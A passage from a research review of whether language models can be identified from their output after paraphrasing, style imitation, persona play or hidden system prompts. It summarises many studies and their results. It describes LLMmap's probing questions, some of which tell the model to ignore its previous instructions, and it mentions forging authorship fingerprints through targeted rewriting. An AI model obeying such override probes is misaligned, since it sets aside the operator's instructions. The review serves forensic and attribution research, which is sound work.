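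Studies of whether texts can be identified as human or machine-written give less direct evidence. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, argue that a paraphraser leaves its own signature on a text instead of removing the generator's. Their evidence comes from nine detectors of machine text and one paraphraser, Dipper. After paraphrasing, five of the nine detectors separated machine texts from untouched human texts better overall, though all nine caught fewer machine texts at a fixed cutoff. The scores of machine texts also became more uniform. A mark common to all machine rewriting would produce the same results, so these findings do not show that the rewriting model can be identified.

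Tripto and colleagues' results on the "human or machine?" question varied with the type of text. On news articles paraphrased by ChatGPT, a fine-tuned detector scored higher when the original writer counted as the author (0.83) than when ChatGPT did (0.60). On paraphrased explanations from Reddit, it scored higher when ChatGPT counted as the author (0.88) than when the original writer did (0.51). The researchers suggest that paraphrasing changes informal writing more, because formal writing follows similar conventions whoever produces it.

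### When the task itself is rewriting

Modarres and colleagues found that models are hard to tell apart when they rewrite a passage that the user supplies, which suggests that not every rewriter leaves a strong mark of its own. They chose five types of task, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol draft 40 prompts for each, and tested a classifier they had trained on other prompt collections. The table shows the share of each model's answers that the classifier attributed correctly (chance is 12.5%). Source synthesis means combining four supplied notes into one text.

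| Model | Explanation | Argument or advice | Creative writing | Rewriting | Source synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.5% | 100% | 95% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 55% | 90% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 70% | 92.5% | 75% | 47.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5% | 100% | 90% | 40% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 85% | 30% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.5% | 92.5% | 100% | 15% | 15% |
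| Qwen3 32B | 80% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 12.5% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.5% | 82.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 15% |
| All eight | 84.7% | 95.3% | 87.8% | 35.9% | 39.4% |

Accuracy varied widely between models, despite the low averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick accounted for 76 of the 126 correct attributions in source synthesis, while several other models were close to chance. Those two may have scored high partly because the classifier named them too often on this kind of task. The table can't rule this out because it does not count the texts by other models that were wrongly attributed to them.

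Vocabulary features, the strongest group elsewhere, scored only 27.8% on rewriting, compared with 90.6% on creative writing. Eight rewrites of the same passage share much of its vocabulary. To try to remove that shared part, Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight answers to each prompt and subtracted the average from each answer's embedding. Accuracy with the embedding rose from 30.3% to 48.8% on rewriting, and from 26.3% to 53.1% on source synthesis. The models do rewrite the same passage differently, but the passage itself hides much of the difference. An investigator with a single text could not use this method, because it requires every candidate's answer to the same prompt.

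These results are compatible with the finding that a rewritten text reflects its rewriter. A mark shared by machine rewriters would be enough to explain Shill and Nandi's evidence. Tripto and colleagues found marks specific to ChatGPT and PaLM 2, but the other four language models on their list had no chat training. It is easier to recognise a chat model's polished prose among such candidates than to tell apart eight current chat models that have all rewritten the same passage. Retraining does not explain the disagreement, since neither classifier had trained on the kind of rewritten text it was tested on.

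A model therefore seems to leave a mark on text it rewrites, though one that varies in strength and is usually weaker than its fingerprint when it writes freely. GPT-4.1 leaves little trace when it rewrites, and if the same is true of GPT-4o mini, that may partly explain why so much of the source survived its paraphrases. A better test would be to have several current models rewrite each other's texts, then train one classifier to identify the source and another to identify the rewriter. Sun, Modarres, Tripto and their colleagues each ran only part of that experiment.

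Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* that rewriting a text to target a chosen model can make classifiers attribute the text to that model. A classifier's result is therefore weak evidence of a text's origin when someone may have rewritten it.

### Several rounds of rewriting

Tripto and colleagues had each paraphraser rewrite its own output twice more. The table gives the best classifier's F1 score when the original source counts as the author.

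| Paraphraser | Original | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Dipper | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Pegasus | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Most of the drop in the classifier's scores comes in the first round of rewriting. After one rewrite by ChatGPT, a text is close to ChatGPT's ordinary style, so another ChatGPT rewrite has little left to change. Tripto and colleagues also measured style separately and found a large shift in the first round and small ones afterwards, which fits this explanation. Content changed much less throughout. The classifier was not retrained, so its low scores do not show how much evidence of the source a retrained one could still find.

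Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, did retrain their classifiers after each round of rewriting, but to distinguish human ideas from machine ideas. They took 846 computer science papers published before ChatGPT's release, extracted the problem each paper addressed, and had language models propose their own solutions. Language models then summarised both the human and the machine ideas and rewrote them in four further rounds. Every text the classifiers received was therefore machine-written, whether the idea came from a person or a model.

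The best classifier's F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 92.3 after the first summary and 83.4, 70.9, 65.1 and 63.2 at the next four stages. Guessing would give about 50. Across all the classifiers and training schemes tested, F1 fell by an average of 25.4 points from the first stage to the fifth. The decline was more gradual than in Tripto and colleagues' experiment, and retraining did not prevent it.

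Repetition alone may not be responsible, because the rounds did more than paraphrase. Shahriar and colleagues used four kinds of rewriting, never the same kind twice in a row: a general restatement, a version for non-experts, a brief summary and a detailed technical account. The version for non-experts made the origin hardest to detect, probably because it replaced technical terms with everyday words. In the first round, words such as "adaptive", "hybrid" and "dynamically" had been strong signs that an idea came from a machine. Each summary also dropped content that a careful paraphrase would have kept.

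## Asking a model to write in another voice

A user can ask a model to write in someone else's style from the start, rather than to rewrite a finished text. Suppose a user shows Claude several product reviews by one customer and asks for a new one in the same style. Readers might ask whether the review passes as the customer's, whether a machine wrote it, or which model wrote it. Only the last question concerns the model fingerprint.

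How well the review imitates Anna doesn't determine whether its source can be identified. It might sound nothing like her and still give no clue to its source, if every model makes the same mistakes when imitating her. It might also fool her friends while some habit they don't notice, such as curly apostrophes, points to one company's models. Most studies of imitation test only whether a text passes as a particular person's or as human, so they provide little evidence about attribution.

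### Six models imitating 100 reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, collected evidence on all three questions. They chose 100 people from a public collection of Amazon reviews, selecting those whose style varied little from one review to the next. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model imitated one person at a time, reading three of their reviews and writing a new one of 600 to 900 words about a type of product that the three did not cover. One prompt contained only an instruction to write in the person's style. A longer one listed features to imitate, such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and included a rule against copying. With two sets of examples and two prompts per person, each model wrote 400 reviews.

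To judge whether a review passed as the person's own, the researchers used LUAR, a program trained to place texts by the same author close together. Two genuine reviews were 0.197 apart on average if one person wrote both, and 0.371 if different people did. The cutoff that best separated the two cases was 0.265. Among Claude Opus 4.5's reviews, 2.5% fell below the cutoff, as did 1.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's. No reviews from either GPT model or DeepSeek 3.2 did.

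Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. Under the simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the examples. There were only 58 such matches between the reviewers' own two sets of reviews. Forbidding copying in the prompt reduced Gemini's total only to 690.

Gupta and Ishihara then trained a classifier to sort the reviews into seven sources, the six models and the human reviewers. They split the training and test data by reviewer. The classifier used only the frequencies of words and word pairs, and it was right about 87% of the time, compared with about 14% by chance. It correctly labelled over 95% of the human reviews. Its accuracy was lowest for Gemini 3 Pro, at under 74%. It most often mislabelled Gemini's reviews as human, unsurprisingly, because many of Gemini's sentences were written by humans.

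The models therefore remain identifiable while imitating other people, at least to a retrained classifier. That classifier may have learned how each model imitates a reviewer rather than the features that identify its ordinary writing. The study includes no ordinary reviews by the same models, so it cannot show how much the imitation lowered accuracy.

Some of the signal may be typographical. Six contractions, including "I've", "don't" and "you're", each appear twice in the list of the 20 most useful words and word pairs, most likely because the program counted versions with straight and curly apostrophes as different words. Neither prompt mentioned apostrophes, and an editor could standardise them in seconds. Wording also mattered, as "Compared" was the most useful word for recognising Grok and "great" was among the most useful for recognising humans.

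### Passing as the requested author

Other studies report much higher success rates, but their results need careful reading. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could imitate 400 ordinary writers of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. For each real text, a model received a summary of it and five other texts by the same person. A verifier, a program trained to decide whether two texts have the same author, then compared the imitation with the real text. As a baseline, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone. GPTZero, a commercial detector, separately judged whether each imitation was written by a human or a machine. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

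| Type of text | Accepted as the author's, no examples | Accepted as the author's, five examples | Judged human, no examples | Judged human, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.9% | 97.4% | 0.4% | 20.5% |
| Email | 86.0% | 96.4% | 1.9% | 54.3% |
| Forum posts | 53.3% | 65.9% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Blogs | 10.4% | 21.3% | 0.8% | 18.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models imitate people fairly well in structured formats such as news and email, and badly in informal ones. Their baseline weakens the claim about structured formats. The verifier accepted 93.9% of the news articles that Gemini wrote without seeing any of the journalist's work. Gemini could not have imitated a style it had not seen, so the verifier was probably responding to the content of the summary or to the conventions of news writing. Examples of the writer's work added only 3.5 points for news, compared with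 10 to 13 for the other types of text, although news had little room to improve. In a follow-up test with three models, raising the number of examples from two to ten made little difference.

*How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?* (Jemama and Kumar, 2025) reports the highest success rates. The study tested five open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families on academic essays, with 1,000 authors for each type of prompt. Its verifier measures how far apart two texts are in their short character strings and their embeddings, then classifies that distance as more typical of texts by one author or by two. It was right 97.5% of the time on human essays. The table also shows perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, for the two Llama models.

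| What the model received | Accepted as the author's, range over five models | Perplexity, Llama 3.3 70B | Perplexity, Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics about the author's style | 3.1–6.9% | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| One paragraph by the author | 67.6–94.7% | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Two paragraphs by the author | 91–100% | 16.4 | 15.2 |
| First half of an essay, to continue | 96.9–100% | Not reported | Not reported |

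Both Llama models reached 99.9% when they continued an author's essay, but staying on topic may have raised their scores. Jemama and Kumar built their pairs from the first and last 500 words of each essay, so the "same author" examples seem to have come from the same essay. Two halves of an essay share a topic as well as a writer, and a continuation shares that topic too. Topic cannot explain everything, because the prompts with one paragraph told the models to write about something else, and the verifier still accepted most of the results.

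Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, put GPT-4o through a harder test. For each type of text (emails, text messages and tweets), GPT-4o rewrote a passage by one person in the style of many others. The prompts ranged from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted on them. Six verification methods from forensic linguistics then scored the results as log-likelihood ratios:

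log-likelihood ratio = log [probability of the evidence if the target wrote the text / probability of the evidence if someone else did]

A positive value is evidence that the target wrote the text, and a negative value is evidence that someone else did. The great majority were negative, and no prompt was consistently better than the others. The design may have made imitation look harder than it is. GPT-4o was rewriting existing passages, and paraphrases keep traces of their source, so some of the negative values may be due to the original writer's style.

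The choice of verifier probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Jemama and Kumar used a general-purpose embedding and character strings, which are affected by subject matter. Gupta and Ishihara used LUAR, which is trained on authorship, and Zeng and Nini included it among their six methods. The type of text matters too, since formal essays may differ less from a model's ordinary prose than tweets do.

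Five of Gupta and Ishihara's six models imitated a person more closely when that person's sample reviews were more alike. An unusual style was not reliably easier or harder to imitate.

### Looking machine-written

A text can pass as a particular author's and still look machine-written. Jemama and Kumar tested this with perplexity, which they calculated with GPT-2, an early language model. For a text of *N* tokens,

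perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token | preceding tokens))

where *p* is the probability GPT-2 gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 30 means that GPT-2 was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Human essays averaged 29.5. The generated texts averaged about half that (the paper gives both 15.2 and 16.1). About 90% of the generated texts had a perplexity of 20 or less, compared with roughly 15% of the human ones.

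Jemama and Kumar conclude that matching an author's style is separate from escaping detection. Their main comparison is between the 99.9% agreement for continuations and this low perplexity, but they do not report perplexity for continuations separately. The results with two paragraphs support their conclusion more directly. In that condition, the verifier accepted 98.8% of Llama 4 Scout's texts, which had an average perplexity of 15.2.

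Wang and colleagues' follow-up tests support the same conclusion. When they chose example texts about as long as the forum post to be imitated, the share of imitations that GPTZero classified as human rose from 10.9% to 51.5%, while the verifier's acceptance rate barely changed, from 68.1% to 70.1%. When they gave the models the opening words of the real email, the share classified as human rose from 36.8% to 46.5%, but the acceptance rate fell from 95.4% to 90.6%. So the same change to a prompt can make a text look more human but less like the author's.

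LUAR and STAR, two verifiers trained on authorship, rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini suggest that these programs may be partly detecting machine writing. If so, a rejection does not necessarily mean that the model got the person's style wrong.

Zeng and Nini also found that GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the target authors' own texts. This is compatible with the low perplexity of generated essays, because vocabulary measures ignore word order, while perplexity depends on how well each word fits what came before. A model can use many different words and still be predictable if it puts each one where a reader would expect it. Someone who texts the same few slang words in odd places is hard to predict despite having a small vocabulary.

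None of this shows which model wrote a text. Low perplexity is common in machine-written text generally, so it cannot distinguish one model from another. GPTZero's results hint that differences between models remain. It classified 54.3% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's imitated emails as human, but only 16.9% of GPT-4o's, although both models received the same examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is better at recognising text from GPT models, which would mean that the imitations kept some trace of the model that wrote them.

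### The claim that fingerprints survive style instructions

Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) make a much stronger claim in the first sentence of *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, which is that models have consistent fingerprints even when a prompt asks for different writing styles. The paper comes from Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI text. It did not test this claim, though such a test would have been the most direct evidence available on style instructions.

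Bitton and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognise texts from four model families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. They accepted an attribution only when all three classifiers agreed. The classifiers disagreed on 1.06% of 200,000 test texts, and about 99.9% of the remaining attributions were correct. The paper does not report accuracy separately for texts written under style instructions. The results therefore show that the families are easy to tell apart across the test set as a whole, but not whether this holds when the requested style changes.

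Requiring agreement also let the system decline unfamiliar texts, though not reliably. The classifiers failed to agree on 99.3% of texts by phi-4, a Microsoft model outside the four families, and on all texts by Grok-1. But they agreed that 74.2% of texts by DeepSeek-R1 came from OpenAI.

Bitton and colleagues cite *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) for the claim about writing styles. The paper measures how varied a model's vocabulary, grammar and meaning are across many texts. Its main comparison covers six models and five tasks, including translation, summarising and storytelling, and deliberately keeps the instructions minimal. Guo and colleagues also examine how prompt wording affects variety. But a measure of variety cannot show that fingerprints persist, because two models can produce equally varied texts and still be easy to tell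 apart.

Bitton and colleagues also say that fingerprints are consistent across domains, meaning different subjects and types of text. This claim has better support, since McGovern and colleagues also found fingerprints to be robust across domains. However, a style instruction is a different kind of change, because it may directly tell a model to drop habits it could otherwise keep when switching from essays to news.

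Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synergizing Stylometrics with Semantics*, use the term "style inertia" for habits that a model keeps whatever the topic. They cite Bitton and colleagues for the idea, including the claim that fingerprints persist when a prompt asks for a different style. Their system combines an embedding with measures such as sentence length, the share of nouns and verbs, and the depth of grammatical structure. They tested whether it could tell which of six models, or a human, had written essays, news stories and Wikipedia text. Its average F1 score on the Wikipedia set was 95.6%.

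Lu and colleagues also set out to test robustness to short texts, scarce training data and changes of domain. Their work adds evidence that fingerprints are stable across topics. But none of these tests involves telling a model to write differently, so they repeat the claim about style instructions without testing it.

The claim may still be partly true. Plain-text and length instructions lowered the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' retrained classifier by only a few points, but those instructions did not ask the model to change its voice.

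### Models imitating one another

An experiment posted online in 2026 tested a more demanding instruction, asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer as one another. It was mainly designed to train other models on the imitations, and those models picked up some of the imitated style but did not adopt the imitated model's name. The imitations are also useful evidence because the target is another model, whose fingerprint can be measured.

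Each model answered the same 1,000 prompts from No Robots, a collection of requests and answers written by people. It first answered normally, then imitated each of the other two models in two ways:

- **By name.** The prompt told the model to answer as if it were ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and to imitate how that model would approach the request and phrase its answer.
- **By example.** The prompt showed three answers by the target model without naming it. The model had to infer how that assistant worked and answer the new request in the same way, without copying distinctive phrases.

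The researchers trained a classifier on the ordinary answers, using DeBERTa, an existing language model. It identified the right model for 82.1% of held-out answers, where chance is 33.3%. They then applied it to the imitations without retraining. For each text, the classifier gives each of the three models a score, and the scores add up to 100%. The researchers measured

shift = average score for the target on the imitations − average score for the target on the imitator's ordinary answers

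Suppose Gemini's ordinary answers score 80% for Gemini, 10% for GPT and 10% for Claude. If its imitations of Claude average 30% for Claude, the shift toward Claude is 20 percentage points, but Gemini may still have the highest score.

The average shift was 6.2 points when the prompt named the target and 21.2 points when it gave examples. Every combination of imitator, target and method moved towards the target. The largest shift, 37.5 points, came when Gemini imitated GPT-4o from examples. Shifts were smaller with a second classifier, which used only character strings, punctuation, formatting and length. The imitators' own scores remained substantial, so the imitation was incomplete.

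Showing a model examples of the target's answers may work better than naming the target. Three answers show the target's usual length, layout and phrasing, and the model can continue the pattern. A name works only if the model has learned how the target writes, and that knowledge may be poor or out of date. GPT-4o, for example, came out about a year before Claude Sonnet 4, so its original training data cannot have included Claude Sonnet 4's answers.

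Names do not seem to help much even when a model imitates itself. When the researchers told each model to answer as its own family, its answers became no more recognisable. The average score for its own family fell by 3.3 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Jemama and Kumar's results fit this explanation. Their models almost always failed to imitate an author when they had only statistics about the author's style, but usually succeeded after reading one paragraph by that author.

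The comparison is imperfect because the two prompts also differed in length and wording, and each average covers only six pairings of models. The target's score can also rise without the answers becoming more like the target's. Since the scores add up to 100%, an answer that merely becomes less typical of Gemini will tend to score higher for both GPT and Claude. If the scores for Gemini's answers went from 80% Gemini, 10% GPT and 10% Claude to an even three-way split, the target's score would rise by 23 points, more than the average shift with examples.

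The 37.5-point shift means that Gemini's answers had come to resemble GPT-4o's to some extent. It puts GPT-4o's average score above 37.5%, while answers that gave the classifier no useful clues would score about 33% for each model. Showing the same for the smaller shifts would require comparing the target's score with that of the third model, which the imitator was not trying to resemble.

These results show that a prompt can weaken or redirect the cues that an unchanged classifier relies on. But the researchers did not retrain a classifier on the imitations, so it is unknown whether a retrained classifier could tell Gemini's version of Claude from GPT-4o's. Gupta and Ishihara's 87% suggests that it might, but their models were imitating people rather than other models.

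## Identifying a model while it plays a role

A persona prompt can change what a model writes about as well as how it writes. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the model stays identifiable. In a simulated social network, five models played dozens of characters and wrote 145,090 posts and comments. A classifier identified which model wrote a single text 92% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was 90% on characters it had not been trained on.

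The personas came from Moltbook, a social platform whose members are AI agents. Each persona consisted of a member's display name, self-written bio and up to five earlier posts, which the researchers put in the system prompt. One bio describes an agent that specialises in security audits, code optimisation and market tips. The prompt never named the model.

The five models were all open, had 20 to 32 billion parameters and came from different developers. Each simulation ran for 100 steps, and about 30% of the agents took a turn at each step. On its turn, an agent received a summary of its recent activity, a one-line reminder of its persona and a feed of other agents' posts. It then wrote a post or a comment.

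If one model had played all the cryptocurrency traders and another all the poets, a classifier could have separated the models by topic. Roytburg and Ippolito avoided this by rotating the personas between models. In a run with two models, they divided 20 personas into two groups of ten and gave each model one group, then swapped the groups in another run. Runs with three models used 30 personas, and runs with four used 40. They did 214 runs in all.

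The classifier was a logistic regression that used the frequencies of words, word pairs and short character strings. The researchers left common function words out of the word counts, but the character strings could still capture some of them. In one split of the texts, the same personas could appear in both the training and test sets, while in the other, every test persona was new to the classifier. The table also shows how often a separate classifier, trained on one model's texts at a time, identified the persona.

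| Model | Model identified, familiar personas | Model identified, new personas | Persona identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 98% | 97% | 33.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 94% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 87% | 22.3% |
| Magistral Small | 88% | 85% | 42.7% |
| GLM-4 32B | 85% | 84% | 30.7% |

An appendix to the paper gives the overall accuracy as 86% instead of 92%, but the figures for the individual models fit 92%.

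A second analysis led to the same conclusion without a classifier. Roytburg and Ippolito averaged the word and character frequencies of all the texts that one model wrote as one persona, then looked for the most similar average among all other pairings of model and persona. In 92% of cases, the closest match came from the same model playing a different persona.

Some phrases that set the models apart sound like habits of speech. GLM-4 favoured "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", Magistral "alright listen", and Gemma "you're just" and "stop trying". The most distinctive phrases for gpt-oss were "merkle root" and "audit trail", which partly reflect a preference for technical subjects. A model's choice of subject can help identify it, but it isn't style in the usual sense.

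The 90% figure may also be slightly too high. The researchers used different personas for training and testing but apparently didn't separate the runs, so texts from the same conversation could appear in both sets. Suppose a joke about lighthouses caught on in only one run, between Qwen and GLM-4. A classifier trained on part of that run could narrow the author of another lighthouse joke to those two models without learning anything about how either one writes.

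### Checking that the models played their roles

The classifier could have scored 92% even if all five models had ignored their personas and written in their usual way, but that score would not have shown whether a model stays identifiable while playing a role. Such experiments therefore need separate evidence that the personas affected the texts.

Roytburg and Ippolito trained the same kind of classifier to name the persona instead of the model. It was right for 32.6% of single posts and comments, against a chance level of 2.3% for 43 personas, so the persona instructions evidently affected what the models wrote.

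The persona score is much lower than the model score, which could happen even if the models played their parts well. There were 43 personas to choose from and only five models, and a short comment on someone else's post may reveal little of a character. When the researchers pooled all the posts an agent wrote in one run, a classifier using word frequencies identified the persona 73% of the time.

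These results also show no sign that models are harder to identify when their personas are easier to recognise. Gemma's personas were the easiest to recognise, and Gemma was one of the two easiest models to identify. With only five models, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a text can clearly show both which model wrote it and which persona the model was playing.

The pooled posts also help show where the two kinds of information lie. Roytburg and Ippolito compared word frequencies with three existing embedding programs. One, StyleDistance, is designed to capture style, and the other two mainly capture meaning.

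| Features | Model identified, familiar personas | Model identified, new personas | Persona identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 80% | 70% | 73% |
| StyleDistance | 76% | 74% | 22% |
| Gemma-based embedding | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| MPNet embedding | 72% | 66% | 76% |

StyleDistance identified the model about as well as the others but was far worse at identifying the persona, so the characters seem to have differed mainly in what they talked about. The word-frequency classifier lost ten points on new personas, while StyleDistance lost only two, probably because the words a model uses depend partly on the character's interests.

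This limits what the persona control can show. It confirms that the prompts changed the texts, but much of that change was in subject matter, and earlier experiments had shown that fingerprints survive a change of topic. The personas were also fairly easy for a language model to play. They described AI agents, and their sample posts came from AI agents, so a model could play them without moving far from its usual prose. A persona that writes less like a language model, such as a medieval monk or a sulking teenager, would be a harder test.

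Other researchers have also found it easier to identify the model than the role. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a classifier identified the family and size of the model behind a conversation 98% of the time. It distinguished gpt-oss-20b from the larger gpt-oss-120b with 95% accuracy. Classifiers distinguishing between two system prompts were 91.4% accurate on average, but accuracy was about 63% when there were more prompts to choose from.

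The traces of a role also depend on which model plays it. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to detect stolen system prompts from the answers of the systems using them. They measured success with AUC, the probability that a real copy scores higher than an unrelated system, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model, but averaged 0.725 when they ran on different models.

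### One role for every model

Dietrich's *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* reports higher scores than Roytburg and Ippolito's paper, but only for one role. It is part of a project in which several models assess political statements together. Dietrich was concerned that a model might treat an assessment differently if it could tell which model had written it, even after the system had removed all names.

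Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed 55 statements five times. One statement was that a minimum wage of $20 an hour would reduce poverty without significant job losses. Dietrich fine-tuned T5-base, a small language model, as the classifier. A fifth category, "unknown", contained analyses by Qwen and Llama models.

Five analyses of the same statement by the same model tend to be very similar, so Dietrich split the data by statement. Dietrich trained the classifier on analyses of 44 statements, tested it on the other 11, and repeated this until every statement had been in the test set. The average F1 score was 0.991. It was only slightly higher, 0.996, when analyses of the same statement could appear in both the training and test sets. On 24 new statements, the average was 0.978. Claude and Mistral had perfect scores, and Gemini had the lowest, 0.945.

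All the models received the same analytical system prompt, so the study shows that models can be identified within one narrow role, but not that they can still be identified when the role changes. Some of the cues may appear only in that role. In earlier work on the same project, Dietrich noticed that GPT-5.2 kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated". The phrase is a useful clue in a fact-checking task, but GPT-5.2 would have little reason to use it in a role that doesn't involve checking claims.

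The "unknown" category is also easier to identify than its name suggests, because the classifier was trained on examples of it and in effect treated it as a fifth candidate. The category's score of 0.951 on new statements therefore does not show that the classifier could reject a model it had never encountered.

The training labels are also unusual. Dietrich knew which model had written each analysis but, for the four named models, trained the classifier on Claude's guesses to see whether a small classifier could learn to reproduce Claude's judgements. Claude had seen 40 labelled examples before sorting 900 other analyses, and it got 99.6% of them right. With so few wrong labels, this can hardly have affected the scores, but using the true labels would have been simpler and would have removed any doubt.

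The benefit of seeing labelled samples from the role depends heavily on which model is the observer. Without any examples, Claude named the right model for 70.4% of the analyses, where chance was 25%. The 40 examples raised this to 99.6%. Llama 3.3 70B was close to chance without examples and reached only about 39% with them.

### From the default voice to an unfamiliar role

A stricter test would be to train a classifier only on answers a model writes without a persona, then apply it unchanged to answers the model writes in a persona. This would show whether the habits that identify the model's ordinary answers persist when it plays a role.

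Roytburg and Ippolito's classifier identified models with 90% accuracy when they played characters that weren't in its training data, which shows that each model has a consistent way of playing different characters. The test doesn't show whether this resembles the model's default voice, because the classifier was trained on the same models playing other characters on the same social network, Moltbook. It could have learned how each model behaves as a Moltbook agent. Magistral, for example, may say "alright listen" in every role and never in an ordinary answer.

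No published study seems to have run the stricter test on ordinary prose while keeping the task the same. Ko and colleagues came close with their persona system prompts, but they also changed the genre and did not check how well the models played their roles. The experiment with GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini also used an unchanged classifier, but the models imitated one another rather than playing characters.

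The test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give several models the same requests with and without a set of personas, then train a classifier to identify each model from its answers without personas. They would test the classifier on persona answers to requests it had not seen. They would also need a persona classifier to check that the roles had taken effect, and a retrained model classifier for comparison.

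### Identifying a model by questioning it

In the closest existing experiments, researchers can question the model directly. A company that builds a chatbot often doesn't disclose which model it uses or what its system prompt contains, but an outsider who can talk to the chatbot can ask it questions instead of waiting for it to write something revealing.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies a model from its answers to eight questions. A good question gets different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts. Asking a chatbot for its name works poorly because the system prompt can supply a false one. Many models also misidentify themselves. SOLAR, a model from Upstage, answered that it was GPT-3.

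Harmful requests work better because most chat models refuse to explain how to build a bomb whether they are playing a librarian or a fitness coach, and different models word the refusal differently. Other questions in the final set of eight ask about the size of the model's training data, whether climate change is a pressing issue, and how the model is doing today, in a mixture of English, French and Spanish. Three of the eight begin by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, which weakens the influence of the system prompt.

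Pasquini and colleagues built their question set from about 50 candidates, each time adding the one that raised accuracy most. Their classifier converts each of the eight questions and its answer into an embedding, then uses a small neural network to combine the results and choose among 42 models.

They trained it on simulated applications. For each model, they collected answers under 75 configurations, which varied the system prompt and the randomness of the output, and sometimes added instructions for reasoning or for using retrieved documents. They used half of the 60 system prompts for training and half for testing. One prompt told the model to give relationship advice, and another told it that it was StartupGPT, an expert on new businesses.

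With all eight questions, the classifier identified the right model 95.3% of the time, where chance is 2.4%. With only the first three, it was right about 90% of the time. A second version stores a signature for each model and looks for the closest match, so new models can be added without retraining. Its accuracy was 91% for models used in its training and 81% for models left out of it.

When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the strange questions with 30 random everyday requests, such as asking for a film recommendation, accuracy also reached about 90%. This suggests that the fingerprint is spread across a model's ordinary behaviour, and that the strange questions mainly make it quicker to find.

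As in Roytburg and Ippolito's test, LLMmap's classifier had trained on the same models in other roles. Most of the roles were also jobs for a helpful assistant, with little need for a distinctive voice. The roles still affected the answers. When asked about its training data while acting as a fitness tracker, Llama 3.1 claimed to have trained on users' physical activity.

### How much an unknown system prompt matters

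In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) tested LLMmap and other methods on 12 newer models under 18 system prompts. Ten of these prompts came from public code repositories and resembled those of real services, and most of the ten were much longer than the prompts taken from LLMmap. The researchers compared reference answers that the candidate models gave under a single general system prompt with reference answers the same models gave under the remaining system prompts in the set.

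| Method | General references, 27 candidates | Varied references, 12 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 57.4% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| AdaptPrint | 80.6% | 87.0% |

The first column is close to the stricter test, because the references come from something like the default voice and the target plays an unfamiliar role. LLMmap does far worse there than in its original evaluation. ZeroPrint, which uses questions about computer code, is also wrong more than half the time.

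Both methods improve when their references include other system prompts, but part of the improvement comes from having fewer candidates. AdaptPrint, Li and colleagues' own method, gained six points even though it used general references in both columns, and it gained between 9 and 16 points when it started with one question instead of three. Much of LLMmap's 21-point gain may therefore come from the shorter list, while ZeroPrint's 30-point gain is better evidence that varied references help.

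AdaptPrint works better because it uses the target's own answers. It first asks the target a question that suits the service, such as one about comparing products for a shopping assistant. It asks every candidate model the same question and measures how similar the answers are. It then gives each candidate the beginning of the target's answer and compares the candidate's continuation with the real one. Finally, it asks the target and all the candidates a follow-up question about that answer.

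The target's answer reveals some of the hidden role. A candidate that has read half of a cheerful shopping assistant's reply will tend to continue in the same manner, which makes the comparison fairer. The 80.6% therefore shows that a model can be recognised under an unknown role when the candidates have some of the same context, not that its default voice persists unchanged.

AdaptPrint's questions are also less conspicuous than LLMmap's. A filter for irrelevant questions flagged only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 questions, but 133 of the 144 pairings of an LLMmap question with a tested service.

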